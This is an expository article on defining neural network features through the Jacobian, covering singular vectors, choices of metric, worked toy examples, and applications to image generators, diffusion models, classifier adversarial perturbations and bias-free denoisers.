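# Defining neural network features by local linearization and the Jacobian

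## Features, activations and the Jacobian

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate vectors. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, consists of breaking these vectors into parts that a person can study one at a time. Researchers call the parts features, though they do not agree on what qualifies as one. A network is non-linear, but close to any single input it behaves almost like a linear map. One family of definitions derives features from the matrix of that map, the Jacobian, which describes how much each small change to an internal vector alters the output. Depending on the definition, the features are the Jacobian's singular vectors, the rows of a linear map that holds exactly for one input, or the directions that later layers respond to.

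### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network applies layers in sequence. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to each coordinate. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation is the network's vector of values at one layer for one input. Where a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, researchers call each coordinate a neuron.

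The large language models behind today's chat assistants are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the residual stream, a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both take their input from the stream through a linear projection and add their output back to it. After layer L, then, the activation is the initial token embedding plus a sum of everything added since:

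h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

The formula leaves out normalization, which rescales the vector before each part uses it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) justify this omission by noting that, for a fixed input, normalization is close to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) with a single scaling factor. After the last layer, a fixed unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

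This architecture gives no special role to the coordinate axes of the residual stream. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every weight matrix connected to it to match, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no obvious reason for individual coordinates to be meaningful, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

### What researchers want from a feature

Interpretability researchers mainly want to describe an activation in parts, where the meaning of each part does not depend on the values of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this decomposability. It lets a person reason about one piece of a model without holding the rest in mind. Neurons were the natural first candidate for these parts, and some do have a clear meaning, such as the curve detectors in early layers of vision models. Such neurons seem to be rare in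 language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature and are not fully happy with any of them. The first counts any function of the input, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a protein-folding model may have learned but biologists do not yet understand. They settle loosely on the third, a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular.

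Other papers also use "feature" inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers apply the word to individual neurons, directions in activation space, entries of a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. They don't specify what kind of geometric structure it must be.

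### The linear representation hypothesis

Most current methods assume that features are represented linearly. Each feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum a1 W1 + a2 W2 + …, where W1, W2, … are the directions and a1, a2, … are the strengths of the features. The strengths can depend non-linearly on the input, but the activation is a linear function of the strengths. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts are encoded this way, with directions that are the same for every input. If it holds, a researcher can measure a concept by projecting the activation onto its direction, and can strengthen the concept by adding more of that direction. Much of the early support for the hypothesis came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

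An n-dimensional space can contain far more than n nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear representation can hold more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this superposition. Sparse autoencoders, the most widely used tool built on these ideas, are small networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

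One decent reason to expect features to have fixed directions is that a neuron in the next layer can then pick out a feature with a single weighted sum, whereas a non-linear code would take further layers to decode. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) goes further, arguing that linear communication between the parts of a model makes context-invariant directions necessary.

The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is mixed, and some of the difficulty comes from how the hypothesis is stated. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). They collect published counterexamples to the strong version: circles for the days of the week in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition, and concentric shells for token position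 in a recurrent network. These counterexamples need careful interpretation, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles like those of the months can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional and linear. The weak version can't be refuted by any counterexample, since its defender can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of the linear ones.

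Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs at a time. The choice of feature alone can change whether the claim holds. Their example is a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Researchers examined its activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from the activation. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but reached 99% when predicting whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

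They also distinguish between a feature being decodable from an activation and later computation using it. In an example from *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a linear probe decodes parts of speech from the language model BERT with more than 97% accuracy, but when Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes use, BERT's language modelling barely got worse. A researcher may therefore learn little about what the model does from a direction found by decoding alone.

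### Starting from the effect of a small change

Another approach is to shift the activation at some layer slightly for one input and observe how the later computation changes. A direction is of interest to the extent that a small step along it changes that computation. It does not assume that the directions important for one input are also important for another; whether they are has to be measured. The paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes this approach when it characterizes an activation by its first-order causal effect on the model's outputs.

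The approach has its own limitations. It measures sensitivity rather than content, so it can miss a concept that is plainly present in an activation if the later layers have saturated and slightly more or less of the concept doesn't change the output. It also covers only small changes, so it can miss a direction that has no first-order effect but matters a great deal when the activation moves a long way along it.

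The Jacobian makes "the effect of a small change" precise. Let f be a map that takes n numbers to m numbers. Its Jacobian at the input x, written J(x), is the matrix with m rows and n columns whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of the i-th output with respect to the j-th input, evaluated at x. For a small displacement d,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J(x)d

Local linearization replaces f near x with the right-hand side of this first-order expansion. If f is smooth, the error shrinks roughly with the square of the length of d, so halving d cuts the error to about a quarter.

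A map small enough to work by hand is

f(x1, x2) = (x1 x2, x1 + x2)

The Jacobian of f(x1, x2) = (x1 × x2, x1 + x2) has rows (x2, x1) and (1, 1). At the input (2, 1), f equals (2, 3) and the Jacobian has rows (1, 2) and (1, 1). For the step d = (0.1, 0.1), the linear map predicts a change of 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3 in the first output and 0.2 in the second, which gives (2.30, 3.20). The true values are 2.1 × 1.1 = 2.31 and 3.20. The error of 0.01 in the first output is the product of the two input changes, 0.1 × 0.1, which a first-order expansion omits. The prediction for the second output is exact for any step size because the sum is linear.

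The second row of the Jacobian is (1, 1) at every input, so the second output always responds to the same direction, which matches the linear representation hypothesis. The first row is (1, 2) at the input (2, 1) and (2, 1) at the input (1, 2), so the direction the product responds to most strongly depends on the input.

A network is a composition of maps, so by the chain rule its Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of those maps, each evaluated at the input that map receives. If g acts on the output of f, the Jacobian of the composite at x is J_g(f(x)) J_f(x). For example, let f(x1, x2) = (x1 x2, x1 + x2) and let g multiply the two outputs of f. At x = (2, 1), f outputs (2, 3), and its Jacobian has rows (1, 2) and (1, 1). The Jacobian of g at (2, 3) is (3, 2), so the Jacobian of the composite is (3, 2) times that matrix, which is (5, 8). Differentiating x1 x2 (x1 + x2) directly at (2,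 1) gives the same result.

In a transformer, the residual stream adds an identity matrix I to every factor of the Jacobian. If a layer's attention part has Jacobian A and its MLP part has Jacobian M, the layer contributes (I + M)(I + A) = I + A + M + MA. The four terms correspond to the routes a small change can take through the layer: past both parts, through attention only, through the MLP only, or through attention and then the MLP.

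To find the directions in a Jacobian that matter most, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as J = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are the right singular vectors v1, v2, …, which here go by the name input directions. They have length one and stand at right angles to each other. The columns of U, the left singular vectors u1, u2, …, have the same two properties and are the output directions. S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values s1 ≥ s2 ≥ … ≥ 0, or gains. The parts fit together as

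J vᵢ = sᵢ uᵢ

so a small step along vᵢ moves the output along uᵢ, stretched or shrunk by the factor sᵢ. Of all steps of a given small length, the one along v1 moves the output furthest to first order, and a step along a direction with zero gain does not move it at all. For the example at (2, 1) the gains are about 2.62 and 0.38.

Automatic differentiation, the method deep-learning software uses to compute gradients, can multiply a vector d by each layer's Jacobian in turn, from input to output, to give Jd. It can also work backward from an output vector u to give uᵀJ. Each product takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network and doesn't require storing the full matrix J, which has a hundred million entries when the residual stream has ten thousand dimensions.

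### Three choices behind any definition

Defining features by the Jacobian requires choosing which map to differentiate. The map can start at the input or at a middle layer's activation, and it can end at the next layer, the last layer, all the logits or a single logit. In a transformer, a change at one token position also affects later positions and alters the attention patterns along the way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* differentiates the final residual stream, at the same position and all later ones, with respect to the residual stream at an earlier layer. Its variants include only the same position or hold the attention patterns fixed. These choices can determine the conclusion. In the example, f appears to use one fixed direction if we differentiate only its second output, but not if we differentiate only its first.

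A definition must also specify how to measure length, because the largest gain is the largest among steps of equal length, and length depends on the coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out that applying an invertible matrix to a word embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow gives an identical model. After that change, the Jacobian's singular vectors generally no longer correspond to the same directions, unless the matrix is a rotation or reflection. If x1 in the example is recorded in units a tenth the size, the rows of the Jacobian at the same input become (0.1, 2) and (0.1, 1), and the strongest input direction, formerly a mixture of both inputs, lies almost entirely along x2. The ordinary coordinates of a trained transformer are not neutral either. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigate evidence that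 individual coordinates of the stream have a special status that the architecture gives them no reason to have. They tentatively attribute it to the optimizer Adam, which normalizes its updates coordinate by coordinate. Park and colleagues chose a different measure of length and angle, which they call the causal inner product, but Lee and colleagues stress that the construction applies only to the final layer.

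The remaining choice is how to combine results from different inputs. A Jacobian computed on one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and how it uses the concept in that prompt. *Verbalizable Representations* averages over a thousand prompts to isolate the general tendency. One could instead keep each input's directions separate, or pool them and look for those that recur. For the product x1 x2, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) give two different Jacobian rows, and calculus alone does not determine whether they represent two features or the same feature at two inputs.

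## Singular vectors of the Jacobian at one input

The most direct way to get features from a Jacobian is to take its singular vectors. The features of a network at an input x are then the input directions v1, v2, … of J(x), ranked by gain. The first feature is the direction in which a small step of fixed length moves the output furthest. Computing these features requires only the network and one input, without labelled data or a trained dictionary.

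The singular vectors describe changes starting from x, so the definition doesn't measure how much of a feature x already contains. It doesn't fix a sign either. If v1 is a singular vector, then so is −v1, and a person has to decide which of the two directions counts as "more" of the feature.

### The definition on a small example

At (2, 1), the Jacobian of f(x1, x2) = (x1 x2, x1 + x2) has rows (1, 2) and (1, 1). Its input directions are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, which has rows (2, 3) and (3, 5). The eigenvalues are 6.854 and 0.146, and their square roots are the gains, 2.618 and 0.382. The top input direction is (0.526, 0.851) and the other is (0.851, −0.526). To first order, a step of length 0.1 moves the output by 0.26 along the top direction, where x1 and x2 rise together, but by only 0.04 along the other, where one rises as the other falls.

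At (1, 2) the Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The gains are the same as before, but the top input direction is now (0.851, 0.526), 26.6 degrees away from the one at (2, 1). The top output direction is (0.851, 0.526) at both inputs. So the definition gives different features at the two inputs, even though the map performs the same operation at both.

For a real network, J is too large to write down, so researchers usually find the top directions with the power method. They start from a random vector, multiply it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescale it to length one, and repeat. Each round multiplies the component along vᵢ by the square of its gain, so the component with the largest gain comes to dominate. In the example at (2, 1), starting from (1, 0) and without rescaling, one round gives (2, 3) and a second gives (13, 21). Rescaling (13, 21) to length one gives (0.526, 0.850), which is very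 close to the exact answer. The method converges slowly when the two largest gains are nearly equal.

### Dependence on how length is measured

The top direction changes with the units of the input, as in the earlier example with x1 in smaller units. If x1 is measured in units ten times larger, a step of one in x1 covers ten old units, so the rows at (2, 1) become (10, 2) and (10, 1). The top direction is then (0.989, 0.149), almost purely x1 rather than x2.

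Activations have no natural units. Picozzi (2026) points out in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that hidden layers, like word embeddings, can undergo an invertible change of coordinates without changing any prediction.

One remedy is to take the units from data. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations over some dataset. Whitening means changing to coordinates in which the data vary equally in all directions, and in those coordinates the Jacobian is J Σ^(1/2). A step of length one is now a step of one standard deviation. If someone records x1 in units ten times larger, its standard deviation falls by the same factor and the gains do not change. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) whitens activations before computing singular vectors of Jacobians. But the features at one input then depend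 on which other inputs are in the dataset. A direction in which the data barely vary also gets a small gain, even if the network is very sensitive to it.

Whitening deals only with the input side. On the output side, the Euclidean distance between two activations is a poor guide to whether the model's prediction changes. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two activations close in Euclidean distance may produce very different token distributions, and conversely. The alternative is to measure an output change by how far the predicted distribution moves, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, let p be the vector of token probabilities that the softmax function computes from them, and let F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, the Fisher information matrix of p. For a small step d,

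KL(p at x ‖ p at x + d) ≈ ½ dᵀ Jᵀ F J d

The matrix JᵀFJ replaces JᵀJ, and its eigenvectors replace the input directions. *Jacobian Scopes (2026)* explains that JᵀFJ is the exact matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at d = 0, even though it contains only first derivatives of the network. By the chain rule, any term containing the network's second derivatives is multiplied by the slope of the divergence, which is zero at the unperturbed input because the divergence has its minimum there.

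The choice matters a great deal in the small example. If the two outputs of f are the logits of two tokens, then at (2, 1) the logits are 2 and 3 and the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. A small rise in x1 there adds the same amount to both logits, which does not change the probabilities, so x1 has zero gain and the top direction is exactly (0, 1). At (1, 2), the top direction is exactly (1, 0).

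| Measure of length | Top direction at (2, 1) | Top direction at (1, 2) | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, original units | (0.526, 0.851) | (0.851, 0.526) | 26.6° |
| Euclidean, x1 in units ten times larger | (0.989, 0.149) | (0.998, 0.060) | 5.1° |
| Euclidean, x1 in units ten times smaller | (0.060, 0.998) | (0.149, 0.989) | 5.1° |
| Fisher metric on the outputs | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 90° |

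Whether the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) share a feature depends on the chosen measure of length. With the units of x1 changed, their top directions nearly coincide, but under the Fisher metric they are perpendicular.

The Fisher metric is a principled choice because, by Chentsov's theorem, which Picozzi cites, it is the only metric on probability distributions, up to an overall scale, that is invariant under transformations preserving statistical information. Picozzi also tested how well the metric approximates the actual divergence by nudging activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth of 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted scale. This shows that the formula holds for small steps in real models, but it isn't evidence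 that the eigenvectors correspond to anything meaningful.

Ranking directions with the Fisher metric still means comparing steps of equal length in activation space, so it also requires a choice of how to measure that length. Picozzi's method for steering a model needs a reference matrix for this reason. If the reference matrix is transformed along with the coordinates, the method gives the same direction to within 10⁻¹², but if the matrix is reset to the identity in the new coordinates, the direction changes substantially. Looking for the step of one standard deviation that most changes the predicted distribution would combine both remedies. The resulting ranking wouldn't depend on the coordinates used for the input or the output, though it would still depend on the dataset.

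### Perpendicular by construction

Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other whatever the network has learned. If the directions a layer uses are not perpendicular, the decomposition has to mix them.

Suppose a layer reads the direction (1, 0) into one output and the direction (0.6, 0.8) into another. Anyone who could see the weights would say that the layer has two features, 53 degrees apart. The Jacobian has those two directions as rows, but its right singular vectors are (0.894, 0.447), with gain 1.265, and (−0.447, 0.894), with gain 0.632. These are the normalized sum and difference of the two original directions, so neither is a direction that the layer reads. The same happens for any two directions of equal strength that are neither parallel nor perpendicular.

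The mixing is milder when one direction is much stronger. If the layer multiplies its reading of (1, 0) by three, the top singular vector is (0.998, 0.055), a decent estimate of (1, 0). But the other singular vector has to be perpendicular to it, so it is 40 degrees away from (0.6, 0.8). When the top singular vector's gain is much larger than the others, there is therefore more reason to trust that vector than the later ones.

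The singular value decomposition of a Jacobian with n columns gives at most n input directions with non-zero gain. Under superposition there are more than n features, so the decomposition must omit some or blend them. For example, if three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each is read into its own output, the decomposition returns only two directions. Their gains are equal, so any perpendicular pair in the plane is equally valid, and which pair the software returns depends only on the algorithm it uses.

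Singular vectors are also unreliable when their gains are nearly equal, because a small change in the matrix can turn them a lot. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has the top direction (1, 0). Replacing the two zeros with 0.01 turns that direction by 32 degrees. Only the subspace spanned by the nearly tied directions is stable, so reporting the subspace is safer than reporting the individual vectors.

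The fact that singular vectors are perpendicular would be less of a problem if networks also made their features perpendicular. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) found conditions under which this happens. They studied the weight matrix that an attention head uses to compare two tokens. This matrix is fixed, so it is not a Jacobian at one input, but its singular vectors are also perpendicular. They trained a toy model that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features settled into ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they added a head that had to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the first token and another was in the second, those two features became perpendicular to all the others and aligned with the head's top singular vectors. In a run with 100 features in 50 dimensions,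 the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, and all 40 of those features aligned with singular vectors.

Franco and colleagues also prove that, after training, the top singular vectors of a head that responds to a single pair are proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where x is the feature and Σ is computed from all the features that can appear in the token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ⁻¹x points along x and the alignment is exact. If they are correlated, the singular vector is a whitened version of the feature and points in a different direction. In GPT-2 and Pythia, where the true features are unknown, they test a prediction that follows from alignment and find evidence for it. These results suggest that training can make the features that one component uses perpendicular, at least when there are fewer of them than dimensions. The argument doesn't obviously carry over to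 a Jacobian that spans many layers, because such a Jacobian reflects the requirements of many components.

### Image generators

The best evidence that singular vectors can be meaningful comes from networks that produce images, since a person can look at the result of each step along a singular vector. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a vector of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image, and is trained to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Ramesh and colleagues differentiated the image with respect to the latent vector.

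They wanted directions that each change the image in a distinct and interpretable way. The decomposition guarantees distinct changes only in the sense that the output directions are perpendicular as lists of pixel values. It does not guarantee that the changes are interpretable, so they tested this by tracing a curved path through the latent space. They took a small step along the k-th input direction, recomputed the Jacobian at the new point, and repeated this, reversing the sign of the new direction whenever it pointed backwards.

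In a GAN trained on bedroom photographs, the path for the top direction smoothly changed the camera angle but preserved the contents of the room. In a GAN trained on celebrity faces, paths from one starting face mainly changed head angle (first direction), gender (second), age (third), and hair colour together with facial hair (fifth). Most local changes affected only one or two attributes.

But singular vectors of the same rank changed different attributes at different points. The top direction changed the angle of the head at one starting face, gender at another, hair length at a third and hair colour at a fourth. The attribute even varied along a single path. In a GAN trained on simple white shapes, the first path shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged the heart and then began to rotate it. This may be partly because the GAN had only three latent dimensions, fewer than the number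 of ways in which the shapes vary. Still, "the top singular vector" in these models is a rule for finding a direction at each point, and the directions it finds can correspond to different concepts.

The ranking also depends on how length is measured. Ramesh and colleagues measured output change in pixels, which favours changes that alter much of the picture over changes that alter few pixels but that a viewer would notice at once, such as a change in expression.

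The same paper reports a disentanglement score of 92.34 out of 100 on the white shapes, against 84.90 for principal component analysis and 99.23 for the β-VAE, another kind of generator. The 92.34 is for a GAN that Ramesh and colleagues trained with an extra penalty, which pushed the top singular vectors to align with the coordinate axes of the latent space, and not for an ordinary GAN. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation (2021)* has a similar aim and penalizes Jacobian columns that are not perpendicular. When the columns are perpendicular, JᵀJ is diagonal and the coordinate axes are themselves the input directions. Both methods train networks to have singular vectors that are easy to use, which is different from finding features in a network trained without such a penalty.

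### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, applied the singular vector definition with the noisy image at one step as the input x and the activation at the narrowest layer of the denoising network as the output h. They chose this layer because earlier work had found that it behaves roughly linearly, and they used Euclidean length there for the same reason. Methods for earlier generators often used Euclidean length in image space (*Be Tangential to Manifold*, 2025). If denoising is itself random, each noisy image leads to a distribution of final images, and *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the Fisher metric on that distribution.

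Park and colleagues computed the top 50 input directions with the power method, which took three to four minutes per image on one graphics card. To edit a photograph, they converted it to noise, denoised it part of the way, changed x once using one of the 50 directions, and then finished denoising. The edits changed properties such as age, gender, species and texture. Changes made early in denoising had coarse effects, while later ones altered details such as facial expression.

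Moving x along a random direction badly degraded the image. When the random direction was first projected onto the span of the 50 input directions, the image changed in a meaningful way, such as a change of pose, without being degraded. The comparison is only visual, but it is good evidence that the 50-dimensional subspace matters to the model. It is much weaker evidence for the individual singular vectors, since a random mixture of them also produced a sensible edit.

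Park and colleagues also computed the directions with the prompt "zebra". The top five were perpendicular but all produced much the same zebra-like change, so perpendicular directions in x need not be different concepts. Single directions could also mix concepts. An edit that added a beard to a woman's face turned her into a man, which they attribute to the scarcity of bearded women in the training data. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, some directions caused abrupt changes, which were drastic at the very start of denoising.

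The method doesn't label its directions, so Park and colleagues named them by looking at the edited images. *SCALEX (2025)* criticizes Jacobian methods for relying on manual inspection, which limits how far they can scale. Manual inspection also makes the evidence weaker than it looks, because an observer asked to describe a difference between two faces will usually find a word for it.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *JIVE*, tested a different claim more quantitatively. To get more varied results from image models for the same prompt, they differentiated an estimate of the final image with respect to the starting noise, found the four input directions with the highest gain, and pushed the noise in a random direction within the space they span. To first order, the push increases the average squared distance between final images by 2ε² times the mean squared gain of the chosen directions,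 where ε is the size of the push, so the highest-gain directions are the best choice.

They generated 16 images for each of 1,632 prompts with FLUX.1-schnell, a model that needs only four denoising steps. On the 504 prompts in the standard category, the average pixel distance between images of the same prompt rose by 42%. The Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains, rose from 3.76 to 5.14 when computed on a vision network's features. Image quality fell from 0.668 to 0.602, and a score that predicts human preference fell from 28.68 to 25.62. A competing method, CADS, which adds noise to the model's representation of the prompt, raised pixel distance by only 6%, but its feature-based Vendi score reached 6.10. CADS didn't reduce image quality, and it lowered the preference score less.

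High-gain directions therefore move the output a long way in a large modern model, but the comparison with CADS suggests that this distance only loosely tracks the differences people care about. *ELROND (2026)* relies less on distance. It takes pairs of different images of the same concept and computes the gradient, with respect to the text representation, of the model's error in matching one image to the other. Each gradient is Jᵀ times a difference between images, so the Jacobian removes whatever the text can't control and the image pairs determine which of the remaining directions appear, although gain still influences the result. The method then decomposes the collected gradients into candidate features.

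### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

Researchers have mostly used the same kind of calculation to attack image classifiers. In *Art of Singular Vectors and Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018) used singular vectors of hidden-layer Jacobians to construct universal adversarial perturbations. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes a classifier's answer when added to most photographs.

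Their calculation differs from the plain definition in two ways. First, they stacked the Jacobians of 64 images into one tall matrix, so the result is a direction to which the layer responds across all 64 images rather than at one input. Second, they replaced Euclidean length with other norms. A (p, q)-singular vector is the v with p-norm one that maximizes the q-norm of Jv. They set p to infinity, which limits the largest change to any single pixel, and in their main experiments they set q to 10, which puts most of the weight on the units that respond most.

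Khrulkov and Oseledets tested the patterns on 50,000 photographs, allowing each pixel to change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best pattern for each network changed the predicted class of 52% of the images for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet50. Patterns also transferred between networks. VGG-19's pattern changed 47% of ResNet50's predictions, slightly more than ResNet50's own pattern.

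The patterns are textures full of edges, with no recognizable objects or parts of objects. They resemble published images that strongly activate edge-detecting units in another classifier, so some can fairly be called low-level features. As in the small example, the patterns depend on how length is measured. As Khrulkov and Oseledets raised q from 1 to 5, the edges became clearer and the attack stronger. A larger gain at a layer didn't reliably mean a more effective attack. In VGG-16, one layer had more than five times the gain of another but produced a slightly less effective pattern.

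Some of the texture in the singular vectors comes from the network's architecture. Tsuzuku (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, starts from the fact that the singular vectors of a linear convolutional layer are Fourier basis functions, or regular waves. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so it scales each wave separately, and training mainly affects which waves it amplifies. Tsuzuku found that networks of various designs are sensitive to waves of particular frequencies. To that extent, the singular vectors reflect the structure of convolution and reveal little about what the network has learned to recognize. More recently, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2025), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, look for singular vectors with few non-zero entries and report that the resulting patterns transfer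 well between models.

Singular vectors likely give head angles in a generator and textures in a classifier because the small step takes place in different spaces. A generator's latent vector can only produce the kind of images that the generator makes, so even the step with the largest effect usually leads to another plausible face. A classifier takes raw pixels, and most small changes to pixels lead away from anything a camera would record. Training did not constrain the classifier's response to such changes, yet the Jacobian's singular values rank those directions together with the natural ones. Diffusion models fall in between, since a noisy image has as many free pixels as a photograph but the remaining denoising steps can correct some of the unnatural changes. If this explanation is right, whitening should help with classifiers, since it lowers the gain of directions in which natural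 images hardly vary.

Ayyub and Strand report in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* that moving a language model's activation along the top input directions of the Jacobian between two layers changes the model's behaviour. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models (2025)* applies the singular value decomposition to a different matrix, the detached Jacobian, which reproduces a model's output exactly at one input.

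## Exact linear maps that hold for one input

The singular vectors of a Jacobian describe how a network's output changes, not how the network produced that output. For some networks, a matrix can also describe how the output was produced, because multiplying the matrix by the input gives the whole output exactly. The features are then either the matrix's rows, each of which lists the input weights for one output number, or its singular vectors.

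### ReLU networks

For a given input, each unit of a ReLU network is either on, in which case it multiplies its incoming value by one, or off, in which case it multiplies it by zero. Once we fix which units are on, every remaining step is a matrix multiplication or the addition of a constant, and the steps combine into a single affine map:

f(x) = A x + b

The matrix A is the Jacobian at x. The map is exact for every input that switches on the same units as x, and these inputs form a linear region. In the next region, different units are on and the network applies a different A and b.

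For example, g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) returns the larger of two positive numbers. At (2, 1) both units are on, so g equals (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1 and its Jacobian is (1, 0). At (1, 2) the first unit is off, so g equals x2 and its Jacobian is (0, 1). The Jacobian shows which input g returned, but not that g compared the two inputs to choose it.

The constant b disappears if no layer has a bias term. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, prove that multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number α multiplies the output by α, because no unit's incoming value changes sign. Differentiating f(αx) = αf(x) with respect to α, at α = 1, gives

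f(x) = J(x) x

In *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*, Golden, Sandler and York (2025) trace the idea to a 2016 paper on the "extended data Jacobian matrix".

Most trained networks do have biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Jacobian Representation of Neural Networks*, handle them by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals one. For a ReLU network with a single output and biases b1, b2, …, this gives

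f(x) = J(x) x + b1 ∂f/∂b1 + b2 ∂f/∂b2 + …

If we add a bias of 0.5 inside the first ReLU of g, the output at (2, 1) rises to 2.5. The row (1, 0) contributes 2 and the bias contributes 0.5.

Srinivas and Fleuret point out two less obvious sources of bias. Many image networks use batch normalization, which subtracts a stored mean from each value. This mean acts as a bias that is typically much larger than the explicit ones. Smooth activation functions also add a bias, because their tangent line at a point generally doesn't pass through the origin. A feature map built from J(x) alone can therefore leave out a good part of an ordinary classifier's output. Srinivas and Fleuret add the bias terms back to make pictures of which pixels matter to a classifier, though they concede that visual inspection is still the most reliable way to test such pictures.

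### Image denoisers

Exact linear maps have worked best in image denoising. Mohan and colleagues removed every additive constant from four kinds of denoising network, which improved performance at noise levels not seen in training. Ordinary networks trained on faint noise did badly on stronger noise, and their net bias b became very large at those levels. A bias-free network trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, still worked well at 90. Researchers still use the design, for instance in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026).

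In a bias-free denoiser, each output pixel is the dot product of one row of J(x) and the noisy image, so the row is the filter the network applies at that pixel. Mohan and colleagues plotted these rows and found weighted averages whose shape depended on the image. In a uniform area the weights spread out, and near an edge they stayed on one side. With more noise, the network averaged over a larger area. Engineers had designed filters with these properties by hand, but the networks learned them from data.

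The same researchers computed the singular value decomposition of J(x) for ten image patches of 40 by 40 pixels. Most of the 1,600 singular values, or gains, were close to zero. For the non-negligible gains, the matching input and output directions were nearly the same, so the network was approximately projecting the noisy image onto a small subspace. This subspace contained almost all of the clean image, and its effective dimension (the sum of the squared gains) fell roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level. Displayed as images, the high-gain directions showed features of the picture, while those with almost no gain looked like noise.

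The Jacobian of a denoiser also has a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the pictures. A denoiser that minimizes squared error returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, use the fact that, for Gaussian noise of variance σ², the Jacobian of this ideal denoiser at a noisy image y is

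J(y) = Cov(clean image given y) / σ²

An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is therefore a direction in which the clean image could still plausibly vary, given the noisy one. In one dimension, if a Gaussian signal has mean zero and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1, the best estimate of the signal from the noisy value y is 0.8y. The slope of this estimate is 0.8, and the variance that remains after seeing y is also 0.8.

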